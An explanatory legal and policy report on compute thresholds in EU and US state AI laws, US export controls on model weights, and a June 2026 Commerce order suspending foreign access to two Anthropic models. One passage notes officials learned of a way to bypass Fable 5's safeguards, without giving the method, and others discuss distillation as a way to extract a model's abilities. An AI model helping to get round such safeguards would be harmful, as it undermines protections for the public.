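The European Commission set the EU's lower threshold in guidelines published in July 2025. A Tech Jacks Solutions briefing for compliance teams puts it at 10²³ FLOP for a model that can generate language. The guidelines apply the same threshold to image and video generators. A model with a billion weights reaches that level after training on about 17 trillion tokens, so the threshold covers a great many models. It is an indicator, not a strict test, so a model that can do only one narrow task may fall outside the category even if its training took more compute.

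The EU presumes that a model at 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a company may contest this presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The EU exempts some open-source models from part of the lower tier's duties.

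The disclosure statement is the closest thing to a licence in the state laws. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The agency does not rule on whether the model is safe, so the duty is a form of registration. Developers must also renew the statement whenever ownership of the model changes, which is one of the few duties in these laws that a transfer triggers.

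All three states regulate whoever trained the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, license, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York. A company that buys a copy of the weights and runs it therefore takes on none of the duties in the table. The original developer does not need a transparency report when it gives a model to a third party mainly for help developing or evaluating it, because that does not count as a deployment.

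In New York, the $500 million line affects penalties as well as duties. The Act's penalty clause, which allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, mentions only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the clause sets no fine if they fail to.

The outbound-investment rules, unlike the others, restrict money. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's (2024) regulations require American investors to notify the department of some investments in Chinese technology companies and prohibit others. They apply to small investments as well as large ones. Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) reports that the first penalty was $200,000, for an investor that had not notified the Treasury of an AI investment worth about $92,000. The programme is fairly small so far, with roughly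 100 notifications in its first 21 months, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

### What goes into the count

Developers usually train a model in stages. They first train it on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on smaller, chosen sets of examples, and often use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law count the total computation used across these stages. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the first stage and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ puts the model over the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone.

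The state laws are less clear about what happens when one company fine-tunes another's model. They count the original training run as well as later changes, which could turn a small firm that adjusts a very large open-weight model into a frontier developer. But the California and New York laws also refer to the computing power the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only a company's own training counts towards its status. The Illinois law omits those words and is harder to read that way. SB 1047 was more explicit, setting a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuned versions of covered models. The Commission likewise has a separate test for companies that modify a model they did not train.

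The EU counts more kinds of computation than the states do. A recital of the AI Act includes generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. This usually adds little to the total. Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a 405-billion-weight model that generates a trillion tokens uses about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8 per cent of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The total can be much larger if the developer generates many answers and discards most of them. The state laws do not mention synthetic data, so a developer there could argue that it doesn't count.

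Developers can also merge the weights of several models into one, which takes hardly any computation. If only the merging counted, a developer could train two models at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, combine them and report almost nothing. The Commission's guidelines prevent this by counting the compute behind all the merged models. Under the state laws, a merger might be one of the "other material modifications" that count, but the laws do not specify how to total the compute from the earlier training runs.

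For revenue, an affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A technology group therefore cannot avoid the $500 million threshold by putting its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. A minority investor's revenue counts only if its stake gives it control. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which makes it harder for companies to split a training run between them to stay under a threshold. California's law has no such definition.

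### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Models trained with more compute are generally more capable than others of the same generation, and a more capable model can usually do more harm if misused. This relationship weakens over time in two ways that call for opposite corrections.

More and more models cross any fixed threshold because developers keep spending more on training. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30. Its counts rely partly on estimates because many developers no longer publish how much computing power they use. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. If the threshold is meant to pick out the few most advanced models,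 as the Commission has explained, it will have to rise.

The second is that a given level of capability takes less compute every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take only 10²⁵ FLOP about 27 months later. A threshold meant to mark a dangerous capability will therefore have to be lowered over time.

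That estimate is uncertain. The researchers' range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold drop could take anywhere from about a year and a half to four years. The researchers also measured how well models predict text, not how much they help someone build a weapon. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that many of the gains depended on scale, so small models had improved much more slowly than the average implied. If they are right, models far below a compute threshold are catching up more slowly than critics of such thresholds fear.

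Distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can also make a model more capable than its training compute would suggest. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its much larger R1 model. By DeepSeek's own tests, the result outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on several reasoning benchmarks. The smaller model's original training had taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, and the fine-tuning added very little. That total excludes R1's training, even though it was the most important source of the smaller model's skill.

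The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the amended definitions do not mention distillation. Technology's Legal Edge reports that, under the EU's guidelines, a smaller variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose if the original model did. This helps when a company shrinks its own model, but much less when a rival trains a separate model on the original model's outputs.

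No threshold in the table accounts for computation at the time of use, which can improve a model's results without further training. For example, a model can work through a question at length, or try many answers and pick the best. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that this let a small model beat one 14 times larger when both used the same total computation, but only on problems the small model could already sometimes solve. On such problems, what a model can do depends partly on the user's budget.

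A specialised model trained on genetic or protein sequences may be useful for designing a pathogen even though its training took a small fraction of the computing power a general chatbot needs. The outbound-investment rules and the 2023 executive order therefore set lower thresholds for models trained on biological data, but the EU and state laws do not. California's governor gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, saying that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

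Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, concluded in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the existing thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy but defend it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would use evaluations, not compute, to choose the safeguards. A developer can calculate compute before the model exists, and an outsider with access to the records can check it. Capabilities can't be tested until the model exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers try.

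The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because much depends on what the threshold triggers. If a harmless model crosses a reporting threshold, the result is some paperwork, but crossing a licensing threshold means delay or a lost sale, which makes the case for a better measure much stronger. The defence also works only for models above the threshold, because a dangerous model below it won't get a closer look unless somebody has the power to require one.

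The European Commission can designate individual models and change the thresholds by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The states mostly lack that power. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation, but the legislature removed that power in response to objections. In the law's findings, lawmakers acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

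A relative threshold would handle growth in training compute better. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a developer would have to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they often keep secret, so the threshold would no longer be easy to apply in advance. It would also stop covering older models as larger ones were trained, although the older models would be no less dangerous than before.

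The US Treasury has proposed to drop compute thresholds for AI investments. When it wrote the current rules in 2024, it wanted to avoid covering investments in companies that made only consumer or other harmless civilian products, as Mondaq's *At Long Last, Final Rule For Outbound Investment Regulations Published* (2024) explains. In October 2026 it proposed to ban covered American investment in any company from China or another listed country that develops an AI system, whatever the system's size or purpose. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the department's reason: "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models".

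That is a fair description of the problem, but a rule without the number still needs a boundary, and the proposal's boundary would depend on what it means to "develop" an AI system. A company that builds a product on someone else's model and extends what that model can do would count as a developer, but one that adjusts a purchased model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use would not. Holland & Knight expects the ban to reach most Chinese companies with an AI-enabled product, including makers of robots and self-driving cars. The Treasury set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for comments, and the statute calls for final rules by 13 March 2027, according to K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). The 10²³ and 10²⁵ thresholds still apply until a final rule takes effect.

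## Do export controls cover model weights?

No entry on the US control list has named AI model weights since 19 November 2026. A US developer can send a closed model's weights to most foreign buyers without a licence, unless the buyer or the intended use requires one. For the previous 22 months, the list included an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in January 2025 and never enforced. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes it as the first US export control on model weights. The entry's text shows how such a control might work.

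### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry covered the "parameters" of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters meant every value that a model learns in training, so the entry included the whole file of weights but not the code around it. Fine-tuning counted towards the operation total, but collecting and sorting the training data did not. The entry did not cover published weights.

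The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. The architecture and supporting code are often public, or a competitor can work them out, but producing the weights requires another large training run. Someone who holds the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains the weights once and then has the model's full capabilities permanently.

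BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ because companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world, and foreign developers offered comparable models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the bureau did not believe any existing model met the threshold. Soon afterward, in February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with several times the threshold amount of compute.

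The threshold could also rise without anyone amending the rule. The entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model's performance, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for instance, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ needed no licence under the entry. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model when a better one was free. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it. The published model did not have to be American, so a Chinese laboratory could have released some American closed models from control by publishing a strong model.

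For models that stayed in the entry, the licence requirement applied to every destination, including allies. One passage in the rule's preamble, its explanatory introduction, describes a presumption of denial for "every license application", but the regulation itself applied that presumption only to users from outside a group of trusted countries. BIS waived the deemed-export requirement for permanent employees of companies from the trusted countries, so they could work with the weights whatever their nationality.

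Weights trained abroad could be covered too. BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule that treated a data centre as a "plant" and its chips and servers as "major components". If those components were advanced chips or servers subject to US export law, any 4E091 weights the data centre produced were also subject to it. A French company that trained a large closed model in Norway on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a Brazilian company. Further training on uncontrolled hardware would not have removed that requirement. On paper, the rule even applied to a Chinese laboratory that trained on smuggled Nvidia chips and passed the weights to another firm in China, though BIS had little means of enforcing it there.

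### Three transfers under the January 2025 text

The main exemption from the licence requirement was License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It was open to recipients whose headquarters and ultimate parent were in the United States or one of 18 partner countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan but not India, Israel or Singapore. The recipient had to keep the weights outside Macau and Country Group D:5, in a facility that met security conditions.

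A US laboratory that copies a closed model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, to a data centre in Japan to serve customers there is exporting it, even though the laboratory has sold nothing and still owns the file. The AIA exception would have permitted the copy, provided that the data centre met the security conditions, which BIS did not require until January 2026. Chip buyers had to give a signed certification under the same exception, but this requirement did not apply to weights, so BIS might never have learned of the transfer. AIA would also have covered a data centre in Brazil, because for weights the exception depended mainly on where the recipient had its headquarters. An encrypted backup that nobody abroad could decrypt might not have been an export, but the laboratory could not have run the model from it.

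If the laboratory had sent the same file to an internet company in Shanghai, it could not have used AIA, which was not available for Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have presumed that it should refuse a licence. Sending the file to the company's London office would not have helped, because the rule treated a subsidiary according to its ultimate parent. The company could still have been a customer for the hosted model. BIS wanted to control the location of the file, and stated that it was adding no restrictions on applications or on application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which customers' software sends queries to a model on somebody else's machines.

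The third transfer takes place inside the United States. A cloud provider in Virginia trains an above-threshold model for the US subsidiary of an Indian group, then hands over the weights. The file has not left the country and the customer is a US company, so the handover is not itself an export. BIS addressed this case by adding red flag 28 to its know-your-customer guidance. The flag applied when a company provided computing services to help train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States and the 18 partner countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. If the weights then went to India without a licence, the provider risked liability for aiding and abetting the violation.

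A German parent company would not have raised the flag. Even for the Indian group, the provider could continue if the customer credibly answered that the weights would stay in Virginia. This was a fairly weak safeguard, because the provider had to judge the customer's intentions just as it gave up control of the file, and the customer could change its mind afterward.

### Why BIS never applied the rule

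The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of president, but BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) reports that some industry leaders expected the rule to make the United States lose its competitive advantage, while others praised the limits on what adversaries could get.

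The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS filed its new rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026 and published it three days later, with immediate effect. The rule removed License Exception AIA, 4E091 and the product rule for weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). With 4E091 gone, red flag 28 has no controlled item to refer to. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide product rule for advanced chips and an exception for chip manufacturing, both from January 2025. BIS therefore seems to have dropped the control on weights deliberately, not as a side effect of the repeal. Companies can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

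Both of the Commerce Department's known attempts at a successor have been about hardware. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes an earlier draft, which the department withdrew in March 2026, that would have set licensing tiers by chip cluster size. The November rule covers chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.

The November rule indirectly covers some transfers of models. Its licence requirement for data-centre chips applies to computing power provided "to or for" companies from China and other D:5 countries. According to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets "for" to include cases where a customer from another country uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. So a chip supplier may need a licence if it has reason to know of an arrangement in which a Singaporean firm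 rents enough capacity in Malaysia, trains a model and gives it to a Chinese company.

That control does not cover a US laboratory that trains a model at home and sends the weights to the same Chinese group. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that chips in a US data centre have not been exported, so the rule does not apply to them. The result is odd because the American laboratory is more likely to have the better model.

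### What still applies to closed weights

With no list entry to describe them, closed weights will usually be EAR99 and need a licence only in particular circumstances:

| Control | When closed weights need a licence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons end use | The sender knows they will go towards nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons | Buyers whose plans the sender does not know |
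| Military intelligence | The sender knows they are for a military-intelligence user or use in China, Russia or certain other countries | Most other military users in China |
| Entity List | The recipient's listing covers all items subject to the EAR | Companies not on the list |
| Embargoes and Treasury sanctions | The recipient is in a country such as Iran, Cuba or North Korea, or the Treasury has blocked its property | Most of the world, including most Chinese companies |
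| "Is informed" letter | BIS has told the sender that it needs one | Transfers that BIS does not know about in time |

The Shanghai transfer now depends on who the buyer is. If it were Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that BIS put on the Entity List in January 2025, the laboratory would need a licence. A similar company that is not listed could receive the same file without one if the laboratory knew of no forbidden use and had received no letter from BIS. This could be true even if the company worked for the Chinese armed forces, because BIS's rule on military end use in China has applied only to specified items, which do not include EAR99 goods. In 2024 the bureau proposed extending the rule to everything subject to the EAR.

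BIS might not find out about the transfer either way, because US exporters generally do not have to file an export declaration for software or technology that requires no licence. The laboratory's strongest reason to refuse is probably commercial, since it would be handing over its most valuable asset.

Much less of this law still applies to weights trained abroad. Without the product rule, using Nvidia chips no longer brings a foreign developer's weights under US jurisdiction, so controls on items "subject to the EAR" do not apply to them. BIS does restrict the support that American citizens, residents and companies may give to weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence, even when the item is foreign. These restrictions could stop an American engineer from helping a foreign company transfer weights for those purposes, but could not stop the company itself.

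The Virginia cloud provider still has some questions to ask, but fewer than under red flag 28. In May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement on training models for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, supplying advanced chips or related services to cloud companies for such training is a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, wherever the cloud company is. BIS also warned that foreign companies that do the training could be added to the Entity List. The statement is about arms-embargoed countries, so the Indian-owned customer would not raise this concern.

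### Technology or software?

Export law treats technology and software differently, and weights do not fit clearly into either category. The EAR define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, whereas weights are numbers that a program uses. The definition of technology seems closer, because it covers information necessary for developing, producing, using or operating an item, and a model cannot operate without its weights.

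The January 2025 rule mostly treated model weights as technology rather than software. BIS listed weights under technology and used that word in the procedure for classifying models, but the preamble described AI models as "software programs". The entry for weights has since been removed, so the control list no longer offers this guidance.

Whether weights count as technology or object code matters most inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers only technology. BIS can use export law to restrict which of a laboratory's foreign staff may handle weights if they are technology, but its authority to do so is less clear if they are more like object code. The classification rarely matters for ordinary EAR99 weights, because releasing them to foreign staff would need no licence anyway. It would matter a great deal if BIS sent a letter that covered foreign nationals inside the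 country, as the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models did.

Some weights may still come under another entry. The list controls technology "required" for making many specific items, such as missile parts. A model that a defence contractor has fine-tuned on its own controlled design data could plausibly contain such technology, or fall under the State Department's separate rules for military goods. A general-purpose model is harder to classify. It may be able to explain how to make a controlled item, but it learned mostly from public text, and nobody can locate the explanation in the file. No court has settled whether its weights count as controlled technology.

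### Other unsettled points

It is also unclear what BIS can restrict through "is informed" letters. Several provisions let BIS send them, most tied to a specific concern such as weapons or military intelligence. The November rule, which is about chips, adds another. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new provision as letting BIS require licences for "specified" items going to certain persons or destinations. Using any of these provisions to stop exports of a general-purpose model because of what the model might be able to do would invite a legal challenge.

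Nobody has tested in court whether BIS had the authority to control model weights. In May 2024 a House committee approved the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department express power over exports of AI systems, but that Congress did not pass it. BIS issued its rule on weights eight months later under the 2018 export-control statute, which covers technology and software in broad terms, so BIS probably had the authority. The statute also let BIS issue the rule without first publishing a proposal, and BIS could restore a control on weights the same way.

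Companies that exported covered weights between May 2025 and November 2026 face a small remaining risk of penalties, because the rule was still law and the government generally has five years to seek them. Any such case would be very weak after BIS's public announcement. BIS has been stricter about chips. It now maintains that a 2023 rule always covered some remote access by Chinese companies, and WilmerHale reports that BIS wants violators to report themselves.

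### Export lists elsewhere

The European Union's dual-use list, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, added quantum computers and some advanced chips in 2025 but still had no entry for model weights. Britain's list also had none when it added quantum and semiconductor entries in 2024. Both systems can still require a licence for unlisted software or technology, for example when the exporter knows or has been told by the authorities that it is intended for weapons of mass destruction. The EU and Britain therefore treat closed weights much as the United States does.

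China instead keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, and in 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including speech synthesis and personalised content recommendation. The catalogue describes what the technology does and sets no compute threshold. The 2020 additions gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Transferring the trained weights behind such a system could plausibly need a Chinese licence, even if the model was far too small for 4E091 to have covered it.

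## Can access to a model be licensed when its weights stay put?

Most customers of a closed model send questions to machines that the developer controls and never receive the weights. BIS said that its 2025 control on weights added no restriction on this kind of access. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that foreigners needed a licence to use two of them. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before its legality had been tested.

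### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Freifeld reported for Reuters that, according to a person close to the company, the government had tested Fable 5 before approving its release.

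At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, after officials had heard of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered foreign staff at Anthropic's own offices. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

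Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available. It had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so it could not obey the order and still serve people the order did not cover. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that it would comply but disagreed with the decision, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

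On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards but came back first, probably because the government could review a list of its users.

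On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", and Fable 5 returned the next day. He attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. It was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The second letter had mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is more specific. The company had tightened the safeguards, and it promised to:

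- give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- tell officials quickly about serious failures of those safeguards and about patterns of misuse;
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic made these promises in a blog post, not in a licence. If it broke one, the government's obvious remedy would be to send another letter. The company also said it was still coordinating with officials over which other partners could have Mythos 5, although by then nobody needed a licence for it.

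### How a letter can stand in for a rule

BIS usually publishes an entry on the control list and leaves companies to work out whether their products match. It can also impose a licence requirement by sending an "is informed" letter, without adding a list entry, setting a threshold or inviting public comment. The requirement takes effect at once, even for an item that previously needed no licence.

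BIS had fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and it often followed them with a public restriction, according to Just Security. This time it issued no public restriction. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The public could read the order only because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

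Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first, the military-intelligence provision of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching a military-intelligence user in China, Russia or certain other countries. The second, a section of the 2018 export-control statute on "emerging and foundational technologies", allows interim controls and includes informing a company as one way to impose them. But the statute provides for those controls on technologies that an interagency process has identified.

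Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had gone through that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). That may be right for the military-intelligence provision, but it makes the use of the second authority look doubtful.

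### Is a hosted model an item?

BIS can require licences only for "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. The order named the two models without specifying which part of them it covered. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has been there since at least 1996 and did not refer to AI.

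This is still the easiest step for the government. A hosted model includes a file of weights and the software that runs it, and both are in the United States. Whatever the right label for the weights, they are probably subject to the EAR, and a letter can cover unlisted items. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the weights the cleanest fit for export-control law.

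Anthropic might have been able to rely on the exclusion for published software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, calls that argument plausible because Fable 5 had been widely disseminated. Nobody outside Anthropic could download Fable 5, however, so the public had "received" it only if using a model counts as receiving it. The government's case depends on the same assumption, because otherwise foreign users had received no export. If the assumption holds, Anthropic had arguably published the model to hundreds of millions of people before the order arrived. The exclusion would not have helped with Mythos 5, which had a restricted release, and Anthropic's terms of service might have ruled it out for Fable 5 as well.

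### Is an answer an export?

It is harder to say whether anything controlled moves when a person in Toronto types a question to a model in Virginia. The order covered "sending or taking" the models out of the country and their "release" to foreign nationals. The weights stay on the server, so nobody sends or takes them out of the country.

Under the regulations, a release generally requires a foreign person to inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answer but not its weights, architecture or code, so the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. BIS's older guidance on cloud services supports the same conclusion.

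Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that the order was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reported. If he is right, Anthropic could have kept both models running and only stopped its foreign staff from handling the weights. The company did not test that reading, probably because it had 90 minutes to decide and faced a threat of prosecution.

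The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which a customer trains another model on enough of the answers to reproduce some of the original's abilities. Access might therefore be a slow way of taking the technology itself. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing model access to compiled object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat with a model should not count as a release merely because extraction is possible.

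That comparison works only inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. Even so, distillation is only a limited justification for the order. It takes a great many questions, so it would justify limiting bulk querying or checking customers who do a lot of it, but it is a poor reason to cut off a programmer who asks a few dozen questions a day.

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items under its jurisdiction. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both see the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. The bill alone is weak evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. BIS's own support for the bill is stronger evidence. WilmerHale reports that BIS had advocated it, apparently on the premise that it needed a change in the statute.

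### Foreign users inside the United States

The deemed-export rule let the order apply to people in San Francisco. It fits Anthropic's foreign researchers reasonably well if they work with the weights directly and weights count as technology. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could bar some of the people needed to fix the problem, which may be why Lutnick exempted them two weeks later.

For ordinary users, the rule adds no restriction unless a query already counts as a release. Even if it does, a release to a Canadian engineer in California is an export to Canada, which is not among the countries in the military-intelligence provision. The government can respond that the provision covers diversion as well as direct use. Someone in Beijing can open an account that appears to be in Toronto, and Anthropic had no dependable way to tell. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities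 gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or end use, "without precedent". The provision is also about "specific exports", a term that is hard to apply to a ban covering most of the world's population.

### Could the answers be the controlled technology?

A different theory avoids the problem of release: some of a model's answers might count as technology, such as instructions for building a controlled hacking tool. The user plainly receives the answer, so if the user is abroad, the developer would have transmitted technology out of the country. Rozenshtein thinks the legal definition of technology arguably covers such answers.

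This argument has two weaknesses as a defence of the June order. First, Lutnick imposed the requirement on the models rather than on any kind of answer, and he did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone make or use. Second, most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. If a lawyer in Montreal asks Fable 5 to shorten a contract, no technology of concern crosses the border. Rozenshtein therefore concludes that the government could justify a complete ban only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were that reliable.

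The theory would also be hard to apply in general. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, argue that export rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties". A model produces new text for each user, so a developer cannot apply for a licence for an answer before the model produces it.

Rozenshtein made the modest claim that the legal framework was "at least" facially plausible, and he published it on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg released the order's text. The Harvard essay was written with access to the text. Together, the two suggest that the government had a fair case for restricting who could handle the weights, an arguable one for restricting certain answers, and a weak one for the practical result, which was that ordinary customers lost access.

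Other laws would not obviously have been better than export controls for restricting access to a model. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so restricting a service fits more easily under sanctions law. But the statute behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

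### A letter or a published threshold?

The June order shows how quickly the government can act by letter. It came three days after the release and was based on information about one product. A rule based on training compute would have had to cover both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 or neither, since they are the same trained model with different safeguards. Lutnick treated them differently in his second letter. He could also end the restriction in a day.

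The order also fitted its purpose badly because it sorted users by nationality, which Anthropic could not check. Allies lost access along with adversaries, and President Trump refused a British request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo. People usually defend public comment as fair, but it also gives an agency information. Almost any company that runs a hosted model could have told BIS that a ban on foreigners would in practice cut off all users.

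The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That seems wrong for hosted models, because Anthropic turned off two products worldwide within hours, which no agency could do with chips already sold. The company had no way to tell its customers apart, but developers could build one with identity checks, which would cost money and reduce privacy. R Street makes a stronger point when it says that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing answers on to a foreigner.

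Customers bore much of the burden of the short notice. A company's own software tools may connect to a model, and some switch to the newest version automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to trace every such connection and find out which foreign employees could use it. A published rule with a start date would have given them time to do so.

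Consistency is a larger problem, because a letter binds only the company that receives it, while a threshold applies to everyone who crosses it. Anthropic said that other developers' models posed the same risk, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had blacklisted as a military supplier after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Lawyers writing for Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled the company out. Nobody has shown that they did, but the government published neither criteria nor test results, so outsiders could not rule it out. Without that information, a company also cannot easily show that it has been treated differently from its rivals.

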